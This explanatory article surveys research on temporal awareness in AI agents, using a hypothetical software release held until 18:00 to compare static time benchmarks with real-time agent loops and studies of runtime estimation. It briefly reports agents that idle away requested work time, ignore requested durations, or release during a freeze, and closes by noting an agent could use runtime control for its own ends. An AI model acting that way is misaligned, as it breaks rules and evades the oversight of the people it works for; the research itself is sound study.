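# Temporal awareness in AI agents and its bearing on trust in new contexts

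## What does temporal awareness in an AI system consist of?

Temporal awareness in an AI system is the ability to track how a situation changes over time and to act accordingly. It includes simple things, such as knowing the correct date, and harder ones, such as noticing that a morning report is out of date by the afternoon. It matters most for systems that work for hours or weeks with little human attention, because their written instructions stay the same while circumstances change. Most of the relevant tests date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers still use several names and definitions for what they are testing. The work also raises the practical question of whether a system that handles time well should get more freedom to act in places where nobody has tried it.

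### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A language model becomes part of an agent when it is given such tools.

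The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results as text and starts the next round. Each result is an observation of part of the world at the time the tool ran. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. This is especially true when testing temporal awareness, because the harness often keeps track of the time.

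The definition of "agent" is not settled. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, would require an agent to keep a representation of its surroundings and update it from one interaction to the next. Under this stricter definition, a system needs some temporal awareness to count as an agent.

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person approving or checking each step. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a decision developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities and where it works. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. An agent's operating context is the setting it works in, including the tasks, tools, users, rules and pace of change, so two teams in one company can be different contexts.

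### A reader of text without a clock

A language model has no clock. As Garikaparthi writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), it "observes tokens, not elapsed time." If a user waits a month between messages, the model receives the same text as it would after a minute, unless something writes the date into it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes an agent's loop as an observation coming in, an action going out and a new observation coming back. Nothing in that loop measures how long a round takes.

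Time therefore has to reach the model as text. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. If the conversation runs past midnight, that date is wrong until a newer one arrives. An agent can also look up the time with a tool. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, note that this is possible in both Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses of Anthropic and OpenAI. But this only helps if the agent calls the tool when the time matters.

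An agent may check the date and still not use it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clock and an old conversation about an upcoming appointment. Many agents looked up the date and noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but still told the user how to prepare for it. A harness that supplies the time therefore doesn't guarantee temporal awareness.

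### Two definitions and six abilities

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a related idea, situation awareness, long before language models. Mica Endsley defined it in a 1995 paper. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* reference page gives the definition as perceiving the elements of an environment within a volume of time and space, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status. For example, a pilot sees the altimeter reading fall, understands that the aircraft is sinking toward a ridge, and expects to reach it within a minute.

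Endsley's definition requires only knowledge, so the pilot could satisfy it without touching the controls. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) also includes action. It defines temporal awareness as the ability to represent how much time has elapsed and how much remains, to anticipate how others' behavior changes as time passes, and to condition one's own strategy on the current state of time. The paper studies simulated job negotiations, in which agents closed more deals when they were told the remaining time at each turn. Its definition reflects that setting by assuming an opponent and a deadline.

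Neither definition quite fits an agent that works alone on a long job. Endsley's operator has instruments that update automatically, while an agent's picture of the world consists largely of old tool outputs, which may be out of date and don't change until the agent checks again. Endsley's definition also leaves out the agent's own speed, which Sehgal and colleagues address only through the countdown. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add three skills that cover it: predicting how long a task will take, estimating afterward how long it took, and working for as long as the user asked.

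Put together, these sources yield six abilities.

| Ability | Where it comes from | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the present time and the time elapsed | Endsley's perception; elapsed and remaining time in Sehgal and colleagues | On Tuesday a chatbot with Monday's date in its text answers a question about "tomorrow" with Tuesday's appointments. |
| Judging whether an observation still holds | Endsley's comprehension, applied to text that does not refresh itself | On June 5 an assistant tells a user to fast for a medical check-up that was due on May 6. |
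| Following events and revising one's picture | Endsley's perception and comprehension, repeated as news comes in | A booking agent reads that a flight now leaves at 15:00 and orders the taxi for the old departure. |
| Projecting what comes next | Endsley's projection; others' behavior in Sehgal and colleagues | A negotiating agent gives way early, although the other side was likely to concede near the deadline. |
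| Acting at the right moment | Adapting one's strategy in Sehgal and colleagues | An auction agent bids a sensible sum too early and loses. |
| Managing one's own working time | The skills in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | An agent with an hour to improve a program stops after ten minutes and sleeps for the other fifty. |

Su and colleagues open with the check-up example, the auction comes from Sehgal and colleagues, and the idle fifty minutes come from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko.

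The abilities overlap, but one can fail while another works. For example, an agent can read the clock correctly and still trust an outdated message, or notice that the message is outdated but wake up too late to do anything about it. A single score for "temporal awareness" would hide these differences.

### A release held until 18:00

Suppose an agent publishes software updates for a team. At 14:00, a manager messages it that releases are frozen until 18:00, and that it should release a certain update at 18:00 unless the on-call engineer (whoever is responsible for dealing with faults at the time) objects. At 14:05, the agent checks the team's message channel and finds no objection.

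The agent first has to establish that it is 14:00, that 18:00 is four hours away, and which time zone the manager means. Claude Code's scheduler, for example, interprets every time in the local time zone where it runs, which may not be the manager's.

The check at 14:05 is inadequate because it covers only the first five minutes of a four-hour window. By 18:00 it is 235 minutes old, and the engineer could have found a fault in the update since then, but the agent's transcript still contains the line "no objections". The agent has to judge that this observation is now stale (it was true when made but may no longer be), while the name of the update, which it learned at about the same time, is still valid. A careful agent checks again just before the release, for example at 17:59, which leaves a gap of only one minute.

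Suppose on-call duty passes to a different engineer at 17:00, and at 17:20 someone extends the freeze to 19:00. "The on-call engineer" now refers to another person and "then" to a time an hour later, though nobody has edited the instruction. Su and colleagues point to the same difficulty with "tonight" and "tomorrow", whose reference changes with the date. An agent that follows events revises its plan to account for both changes, but one that merely has the two new messages in its transcript, next to the old instruction, may still release at 18:00.

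Projection matters because silence can mean several things. If the engineer is handling an outage at 17:55, their silence is poor evidence that they won't object, and an objection may well arrive at 18:10. Other teams have also been waiting for the freeze to end, so the shared build machines may be slow just afterward. An agent that foresaw either problem could ask the engineer directly, or wait.

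Acting at the right moment depends heavily on the harness. Once its turn ends, the model computes nothing until the harness calls it again, so someone has to schedule that call. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a one-off task set for the hour or the half hour runs up to 90 seconds early, because the company staggers the load on its servers. A task set for 18:00 could therefore start at 17:58:30, inside the freeze. Anthropic advises choosing a minute other than :00 or :30 when the timing matters. If the agent is busy when the task comes due, the task waits for the current turn to end, and if somebody has closed the session, the task does not run.

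Scheduled tasks can also run many hours late. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop* warns that a task scheduled for 9am might run at 11pm if the computer slept all day, and suggests writing a time check into the instructions. The release agent should likewise check the time when it wakes, before it does anything else. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark of agents in interactive physical environments, draws a similar lesson: besides naming a future time, an agent must set up an action that can actually run, keep track of it while it is pending, and verify afterward that it had the intended effect.

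The agent also has to account for its own working time. If the final tests take twenty minutes, it has to start them at about 17:40, which requires an estimate of its own speed. It should look for objections after the tests, not before. It also should not begin a two-hour job at 17:00, because under Claude Code's rules the wake-up would then wait until 19:00.

### The same agent on another team

Suppose the agent does all of this for six months without a mistake, and a second team asks to use it. That team treats silence from the on-call engineer as a no and requires two people to approve every release. Would the agent's temporal awareness be a reason to let it work there unsupervised?

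The question is about autonomy, so sufficient abilities alone do not settle it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest level. The first team's instruction gives the agent a high level of autonomy, because nobody has to approve the release and a person can only stop it. The second team could use the same agent but require approval for every release.

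There is some reason to count the record in the agent's favor. Many of the things that can go wrong with the 18:00 release are timing failures, which are not specific to one team. An agent that checks again before it acts will hopefully do so wherever it works, and the second check may also reveal a rule that has changed since the first.

On the second team, the agent could read the clock correctly, check the channel at 17:59, find no objection and release at 18:00, and still break the rules even though all six abilities had worked. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) proposes an agent design that separates situation awareness from knowledge of the rules. Situation awareness produces a predictive model of what may happen next. What the agent is permitted to do and what authority it has over others are separate items of knowledge, which differ between agents and settings. The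 agent therefore can't infer that it may act at 18:00 from a prediction of what will happen then. The design is theoretical, and a language model does not separate these functions so neatly, so its handling of time and its handling of rules might improve together in practice, but this would need to be tested by experiment.

People seem to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving any step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching it. But their experience was with one product, used overwhelmingly for software engineering, and Anthropic cautions that the findings may not carry over to other domains.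 The second team has not run any sessions with the agent, so it must decide how much supervision it can replace with another team's evidence that the agent can tell time.

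## How does acting in a changing situation differ from answering a question about time?

Much of the published evidence that a language model can handle time comes from written questions with an answer key. The model gets a fixed text, and nothing changes while it works out the answer. The release agent has a harder problem, because its observations can become outdated before it acts. A second team considering whether to trust the agent should therefore check which of these problems the evidence addresses.

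### Questions with an answer key

Three well-known static tests from 2023 and 2024 together cover the order of events, duration and date arithmetic. For date arithmetic, *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asks for the month two years and four months before March 1755, which is November 1752. For duration, *Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives the birth dates of Stella (16 December 1999) and William (3 October 2000) and asks how many days old Stella was when William was 400 days old. The answer is 692, because Stella was born 292 days before William.

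In an example about order from the same paper, Google's Gemini Advanced reads a dated list of Chelsea football club's head coaches and has to say who came before Pochettino. Frank Lampard held the job twice, and his short second spell came just before Pochettino's. The model answered correctly, but it picked the wrong coach when the researchers replaced the names with codes such as E5 and left the dates unchanged. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model had relied on prior knowledge of Chelsea. Most of the order questions in *Test of Time* therefore use codes and invented facts.

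*TRAM* (Wang and Zhao, 2023) is the largest of the three tests, with about 527,000 multiple-choice questions. Its ten tasks include judging how often things happen and choosing the right ending for a story.

In the original results, which are now out of date, GPT-4 was the best model on both TimeBench and TRAM. On TimeBench it scored 19.4 points below the human average of 91.5%, and on TRAM it scored 84.4%, compared with 95.2% for human experts. On *Test of Time*'s questions about order and logic, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 92%, depending on how densely the facts were connected.

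### What newer models score

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a paper on clock and calendar arithmetic, reran these tests on small models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions, equal to the human experts' average. It scored 67.0% when it had to write short answers instead, and 66.9% on *Test of Time*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano scored 89.4%, 43.6% and 32.0% on the same three. Some of these losses come from formatting, because the official scoring program for *Test of Time* marks an answer wrong if it cannot read it. The scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

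Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generated new questions about the order of events, partly because models may have seen older ones in training. For example, a model reads that A comes after C and that B happens during C, and has to work out that A comes after B. The hardest questions involve 16 events and about 60 stated relations. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer 97.5% of the time, but in 22% of all cases it reached the right answer using at least one invalid step. This standard is strict, since one invalid step is enough to fail it, but checking only the answers would have missed these errors.

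Scores also depend on the wording. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) asked models whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare for an event, and who starts on a given date, will be ready in time. Gemini 3 Flash got at least 99% right under all eight wordings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, but between 54% and 68% when it did not, which is not much better than guessing. So some recent models answer such questions almost perfectly, but they may need to reason step by step first.

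It is less clear what a good score measures. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on parts of TRAM and *Test of Time*. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the part a model had trained on, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the matching part of the other test (for example, arithmetic in both). In a further analysis, training helped most on questions that demand everyday or social knowledge, even when the researchers had selected the training questions for their arithmetic or logic. They conclude that the tests largely reward remembering how time typically works.

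The six models had at most 12 billion parameters. A larger model, with 32 billion, gained 3.7 points on one test's arithmetic questions after training on those from the other test, so the result may not hold for the biggest models. But if practice on one written test of date arithmetic barely helps with another, it would be rash to assume that such practice helps an agent act at the right time.

### From a question to a loop

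A static test is a list of texts, each paired with its correct answer. The model produces an answer to a text, the scorer compares it with the correct one, and the item ends.

An agent's surroundings need a richer description. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of states, a set of actions and a rule T that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. In a turn-based ("synchronous") environment, the state changes only when the agent acts. In a real-time environment, it changes after every update interval Δ, whether or not the agent is ready.

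| Turn-based loop | Real-time loop |
|---|---|
| Set the step counter t to 0 and start the history with the opening state, s₀. | The same. |
| Start the agent reasoning from the history so far. | The same. |
| Wait until the agent has chosen an action. | Wait for the interval Δ. |
| Take that action as aₜ. | If the agent has chosen an action, take it as aₜ. If not, let aₜ be the empty action, NULL. |
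| Compute the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). | The same. |
| Add the agent's reasoning, the action and the new state to the history. | The same. |
| Increase t by 1 and repeat, unless the state is final. | The same. |

One test environment is the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. In the opening state s₀, the frog is at the bottom of the board and the cars are in their starting places. The agent reads this state and begins to reason. In the turn-based loop, the program pauses until the agent has chosen a move, so the cars stand still whether that takes a second or a week.

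In the real-time loop, the program waits only for the interval Δ, then checks whether a move is ready. If none is, it uses NULL, which leaves the frog where it is. Either way, it applies the rule T, so the cars advance. The program records what happened and repeats the loop, and the agent continues its unfinished reasoning. The loop ends when the frog gets across or a car hits it.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction a year earlier in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, but with a default action instead of an empty one. In their version of the game Snake, the default is to keep moving in the current direction, so an agent that thinks for too long can hit a wall without having chosen to do anything.

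Both groups measure Δ in tokens instead of seconds so that the results do not depend on the hardware. (The time a model takes to write is roughly proportional to the number of tokens.) Suppose an agent needs 1,000 tokens to choose each action, and Δ is 1,600 tokens. The action is ready at the end of every interval, so the program never uses NULL. Each action also applies to the state the agent was reasoning about, because nothing has changed since it started. Given the same choices, the real-time loop then produces the same history as the turn-based loop. The only difference is 600 tokens' worth of waiting at each step, which the history does not record. The same holds for any Δ at least as long as the agent's longest piece of reasoning.

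If Δ is reduced to 400 tokens, the agent is not ready after the first or second interval, so two empty actions take effect. Its own action takes effect at the end of the third interval, when the state has changed twice. If the agent saw no update in the meantime, it chose an action for s₀ but carried it out in s₂.

A turn-based environment is a real-time environment without time pressure. The pressure depends on how fast the agent acts compared with how fast its surroundings change. For an agent that takes a minute to act, a message channel with one post a day is effectively turn-based, but the same channel during an outage, with a post every few seconds, is not. An agent that moves to a busier team can therefore meet a kind of problem that its earlier record doesn't cover, even if its tools and task stay the same.

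### The 18:00 release in three forms

The 18:00 release illustrates all three cases. In the static case, the agent only has to calculate. For example, it might be asked when a four-hour freeze that starts at 14:00 in London in December will end by the clock of a server in Kathmandu, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead. The answer is 23:45. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* tests models on awkward offsets like this one, and on clock changes that skip or repeat an hour. The answer stays correct even if the manager later extends the freeze, because the question specified four hours.

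In a turn-based environment, the agent has to act. If it reads the team's channel at 18:00 and finds no objection, it can take as long as it likes to compose the release command, since nobody can post a message while it is thinking. An agent can still fail, for example by releasing without looking at the channel. The test designer can also catch an agent that relies on an old check by making an objection appear after a particular action, such as waiting for ten minutes.

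Suppose instead that the environment advances every ten seconds. The agent reads the channel at 18:00:00, finds no objection and starts composing the command, which takes it 25 seconds. The command isn't ready at 18:00:10 or 18:00:20, so the environment processes an empty action each time. At 18:00:12, the on-call engineer writes that the update breaks the payment page. The command takes effect at 18:00:30, sending out the update 18 seconds after the objection.

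The agent reasoned soundly from what it had read, but that information was stale by the time it acted. Schneider and colleagues call this the stale state problem. Their remedy is to add each new observation to the agent's working text while it is still reasoning. The objection would then reach the agent at 18:00:20, in time for it to stop. Checking the channel again just before acting would narrow the gap between looking and acting. To close the gap, the team would need a release system that refuses the command whenever there is an objection on record.

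Delay can also cause a failure without any wrong action. Suppose the team leaves the release to a timer, which publishes the update at 18:00 unless the agent cancels it. An objection arrives at 17:59:40, the agent takes 25 seconds to compose the cancellation, and the update goes out five seconds before the agent finishes. Schneider and colleagues classify this as a failure by inaction, which cannot happen in a turn-based environment. An agent can avoid such failures by reasoning less, but then it is more likely to choose the wrong action.

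The timer also reverses the effect of doing nothing. When the agent issues the release command itself, being slow leaves the update unpublished, which is usually safer, whereas with the timer, being slow publishes it. The harm a slow agent can do therefore depends partly on how the team sets up the job.

### Rules about a whole history

In a static test, each item gets its own score and the order of the items does not matter, but in a loop, the whole run gets one score. In the basic version of Frogger, Schneider and colleagues give 1 point if the frog gets across and 0 if a car hits it. Wen and colleagues count the apples the snake eats before it crashes. A step forward may be safe now and fatal one interval later, so the scorer cannot judge a move without knowing when the agent made it.

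Even the final outcome may not show whether an agent followed the rules. If one agent wakes early and releases the update at 17:58:30, and another releases it at 18:00:30, anyone who looks at 18:05 will find the same update in place, even though the first agent broke the freeze. The rule "Never release during the freeze" applies to every moment of the run, so the scorer needs the whole history to check it.

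Computer scientists have a notation for such rules. In a 1977 paper, *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Amir Pnueli proposed describing what a program must do over its entire run with temporal logic, which has symbols for ideas such as "always" and "eventually". In the notation now common, the rule about the freeze is:

`G (freeze → ¬release)`

The letter G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". So the formula means that at every step, if the freeze is in force, the agent does not release. The scorer checks a recorded history step by step. One release during the freeze breaks the rule, whatever the agent does later. An agent that has followed the rule up to 17:00 could still break it at 17:20.

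In the formula, "freeze" refers to whether a freeze is actually in effect, whatever the agent believes. An agent that misses an extension and releases at 18:00 breaks the rule, even though 18:00 was the right answer when it did the calculation. However, an agent that never releases anything satisfies the formula, and so does one that is always too slow and produces only empty actions. A useful test therefore needs a second rule requiring the update to go out eventually if nobody objects.

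An agent that says it would not release during a freeze has shown that it knows the rule, but not that it will follow it at each step where it could release. *LTLBench* (2024) has the same limitation. It consists of static questions built from temporal logic formulas, using a process that includes NuSMV, a program that checks such formulas automatically. A model could answer every question correctly and still release too early when given control of the release command.

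Behavioral tests can cover only a sample of the histories an agent might face. If an agent keeps the rule in all of 300 independent runs, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it breaks the rule in at most about 1% of such runs. That estimate applies only to runs drawn from the same mix of situations, so it does not cover a team that works differently.

### What static tests leave out

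The wording of a static question about time makes it obvious that time matters. An agent's instructions often don't, so the agent has to notice for itself that, for example, its last check is two hours old. Models may be bad at this, since those tested in TicToc, a test built on conversations with timestamps, rarely mentioned the timestamps.

A static question also supplies all the facts at once, so the model never has to decide when to look for them. The release agent could read the channel once at 17:59, or every minute from 14:00 onward. Reading it once may miss a message, while reading it every minute takes time and money from other work. The best choice depends on how often the situation changes, which the agent may also have to estimate.

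A static test doesn't penalize an agent for thinking longer, although the extra computing costs money. Gaere and von Wangenheim allowed up to 3,000 tokens per answer. Schneider and colleagues test agents in environments that update every 400 tokens or fewer, so a 3,000-token answer would arrive after at least seven updates. The step-by-step reasoning that raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 100% might therefore make it respond too late in a real-time environment. Agents can learn to ration their reasoning, as Schneider and colleagues showed by training a small model on two games. The benchmark Gaia2 tests whether agents keep up with events in more everyday tasks.

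An agent's actions also change the situation it faces next, whereas answering a question leaves the question as it was. If the release agent asks the engineer at 17:55 whether there are any problems, the question may prompt an objection that would otherwise have come too late. If the agent starts its tests at 17:40, they may slow the shared machines and delay its own release. This is why the rule T in the formal description takes the agent's action as an input.

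### What static tests do establish

Static tests are still useful for finding particular faults. An agent that miscalculates the end of the freeze as 17:00 will release too early, however carefully it reads the channel. A tester can find this fault quickly with a written question that isolates the calculation. In a run of several hours, the same fault may be hard to tell apart from a missed message or a slow response. Static tests are also easy to repeat, and generated questions reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers before.

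A low score on questions about time is a warning, but not always a serious one. An agent that can run code can do date arithmetic in one line, as long as it realizes that a calculation is necessary. A high score rules out only one cause of failure. A system can also act at the right time without understanding questions about time at all. A simple scheduled script that can't work out which month came before March 1755 could still read the channel at 18:00 and publish the update if there were no objections.

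## Can agents tell how much time has passed and control how long they work?

To finish its tests in time for the 18:00 release, the release agent needs to predict how fast it will work, track how long it has been working, and stop when its time is up. Several experiments since 2025 have measured these skills, which written questions about dates and durations don't test. The results differ a great deal between models.

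### Where a model can find the time

A model has no clock, but the text an agent reads usually contains plenty of evidence about time. The date in its instructions shows what day the work began, but not how long it has taken so far.

An agent can learn more about elapsed time from its transcript. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched the logs of their agents' runs and found clues about time in every one. Test programs print how long they took, file listings and build logs carry timestamps, and the model's earlier reasoning may include estimates such as "this should take about ten minutes". An agent that lists its files near the start and end of a run can subtract one time from the other to estimate how long it has worked.

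The length of the model's own output is a rougher guide to elapsed time. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs a minute for 6,000 tokens, but it can't observe its own speed. For example, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on consumer hardware (Garikaparthi, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*).

A clock tool gives an exact reading, but only for the moment of the call. If the agent then reasons for ten minutes, it gets no new reading until it calls the clock again.

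### Text length as a measure of time

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked whether models use length in this way. Their token-time hypothesis is that a model treats tokens as units of time, and infers how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. They write the relationship as:

`T_wall = T_tok × V`

Clock time (T_wall) is the number of tokens (T_tok) multiplied by the seconds per token (V). For example, at 0.01 seconds per token, 500 tokens take 5 seconds. V is fairly steady while a model writes, but it can't be used to estimate how long the user takes, because a person may take an hour to write one sentence or paste in ten pages at once.

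In the first of three experiments, Wang and colleagues showed models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. In the basic version, the prompt stated that the same model had written both at a constant speed, so the longer response was always the right answer. Six openly available models from 2024 and 2025 chose correctly between 67% and 92% of the time. When the prompt also gave the token counts, the models scored between 93% and 100%.

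The researchers then added timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time. When the models could also see the token counts, the two smallest were right only 13% and 16% of the time, and two much larger ones 40% and 49%. Two models trained specifically for reasoning scored 94% and 99%. The weaker models therefore tended to judge by length even when they had the timestamps.

The second experiment used 2,017 exam-style questions, with and without a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The plea shortened responses by about 11% on average for the easiest question set and about 6% for the hardest, and accuracy did not fall. Wang and colleagues call this temporal empathy. A simpler explanation is that people who ask for a quick answer usually want a short one. A model could learn that from text without any idea of how long its answers take.

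The third experiment was a game called BombRush, in which a model moves through an 8-by-8 grid to find a bomb before it explodes. Each token of reasoning takes a fixed amount of time off the countdown. Two of the four models that played wrote less per step as the time ran down. A third was already terse and barely changed. The fourth cut its reasoning sharply after the first step, but it also did so in a version with no bomb and no time limit. The game displays the remaining seconds at every step, so a model can react to the countdown without tracking time itself.

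These results support a modest version of the hypothesis. Models treat longer texts as taking longer to write, and some write less when they are shown that a limit is near. But none of the experiments required a model to work out how many seconds had passed. Length is also a poor measure of elapsed time for an agent that spends most of its time waiting, because the four hours before the 18:00 release might add only a few lines to its transcript.

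### Guessing one's own runtime in seconds

In Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, four models estimated in seconds how long each of 68 short tasks would take them, then did the task. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to building a search engine for text patterns, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

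A scheduler can sometimes work without exact durations if it knows which of two jobs will take longer. The models ranked random pairs of tasks almost perfectly, because the durations often differed by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi then assembled 26 harder pairs, and accuracy on these fell to between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 11 of these pairs, the task that sounded harder was supposed to finish sooner. GPT-5 got only two of those right, seemingly because it judged by how hard the tasks sounded.

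Those 11 pairs are thin evidence, however. In one, the tasks took 8.3 and 8.4 seconds, a difference too small to matter for scheduling. The near-perfect result on random pairs is probably more relevant to an agent deciding whether to start a five-minute job or a two-hour one.

The models' time estimates were no better after the tasks were done. Without timestamps, GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting about 8 seconds had taken 42 seconds. In a trial of six longer tasks with tools, it answered "30 seconds" after working for ten minutes. Feedback helped somewhat, but after being told it had overestimated one task about fourfold, GPT-5 was still off by a factor of two to four on individual new tasks.

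Garikaparthi concludes that the limitation is architectural and that adding external timestamps will not be enough to overcome it. That may be right about how well a model can detect the passage of time while it is writing. But the limitation may not matter for an agent, because agents' transcripts are full of timestamps.

### The same questions for newer agents

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied similar questions using much newer models and much longer tasks. Their benchmark, AgentTime, combines 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and covers science questions, programming, computer use and AI research. The main experiments tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. All three ran at maximum reasoning effort and could check the time.

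Each agent forecast how long it would take to do a task, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median runtimes were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Fable's forecasts were too high 63% of the time, Astra's 66% and Sol's 83%.

The paper measures errors by their typical deviation, which is the geometric mean of the factor by which each run's estimate was off. If the true time is one hour, estimates of 30 minutes and two hours are both off by a factor of 2. The typical deviation of the forecasts was 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

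These errors are large, but the forecasts were still informative because they rose roughly in proportion to the actual runtimes. Much of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, so a user could divide its forecasts by three to get a rough but usable schedule.

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Fable 5 and Sol distinguish their own speed from ours, though not accurately enough. In a preliminary study for AgentTime, their estimates were about four and three times longer, respectively, for a skilled human than for themselves. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a compiler, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. These models therefore don't seem to simply repeat the durations of human work from their training data, although Garikaparthi's results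 do fit that explanation.

Judging the time afterward was much easier for the agents. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked them how long they had taken after 23 of the tasks. Sol's typical deviation was only 1.07 when it could read its transcript as usual. With an extra tool that displayed the elapsed time, all three agents were almost exact.

The researchers then stripped the timestamps and other time cues from the transcripts. Sol's typical deviation rose to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from the ten science questions in the sample. Without them, the figures were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. In 29 of its 46 replies, Astra gave no number until the researchers asked again, which seems reasonable, since it had no good way to answer.

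The agents evidently work out elapsed time by reading timestamps, and have little sense of it otherwise. That fits Garikaparthi's account of what models lack. But ordinary timestamps were nearly enough for agents to tell how long a finished job took, which counts against the pessimism about timestamps. The practical danger is that an agent loses them, for example when a harness shortens an old transcript to save space.

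### Working for as long as the user asked

An agent may know how long it has worked and still stop at the wrong time. To test whether agents stop when they should, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told them to work on each task for a full set period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent did each task three times from scratch, with a different period each time. Each period was typically four times as long as the one before, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, so an agent faced both too little time and too much.

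The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, but only four tasks had requests above 8.3 hours. The researchers removed the original benchmarks' time limits and hid their own timer from the agent. A hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the task's longest request, which happened 41 times. Otherwise, nothing forced the agent to stop on time.

The results below cover 1,991 runs. A run was on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested period.

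| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

A typical deviation of 1.18 means that a one-hour request might end after 51 or 71 minutes. At 2.86, it might end after 21 minutes or nearly three hours. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, and the band is narrow for short requests, allowing less than four seconds either way on a 75-second request.

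The slope, β, measures how strongly the runtime responds to the requested time, with runtime growing as the requested time raised to the power β. A slope of 1 means that doubling the requested time doubles the runtime, and a slope of 0 means that the requested time has no effect. The researchers compared only runs of the same task, because harder tasks had longer requested times and would have taken longer anyway. Fable's slope of 0.24 means that requesting 16 times as much time made it work about 1.9 times longer (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). The same increase made Sol work 5 times longer and Astra 12 times longer.

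Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. It responded more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on the five benchmarks of that kind and 0.16 on the other thirteen.

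Fable may have missed the requested times because it couldn't tell the time or because it didn't treat the request as binding, and there is evidence for both. When it looked back with its transcript intact, its time estimates were off by a factor of only about 1.4, so ignorance of the time can hardly explain all of its much larger misses here, although the look-back test used fewer tasks. On the other hand, Fable tended to think first and start counting only when it first checked the clock. In one run, when asked to take 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

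Sol and Astra used the same harness, so the difference between them comes from the model. To test whether the harness explained Fable's results, the researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. Astra's slope fell from 0.92 in Codex to 0.78 in Claude Code, and Fable's rose from 0.07 in Claude Code to 0.23 in Codex. The gap between the two models was about 0.7 in either harness, so the model mattered far more than the harness.

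But after the swap, Astra's share of on-time runs dropped from 61% to 27%, and all of its misses were late. Part of the drop may come from OpenRouter, the service that connected the models to the swapped harnesses, since Astra was also on time less often when the researchers used OpenRouter with Codex. A team that needs precise timing should therefore test the agent again after changing the harness or provider, even if the model stays the same.

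These results come from one wording of the instruction and one run per request, with models from only two companies. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that training on instructions about duration could teach this kind of control, but they did not test that. They also point out that control over runtime has risks, because an agent could use it for its own ends.

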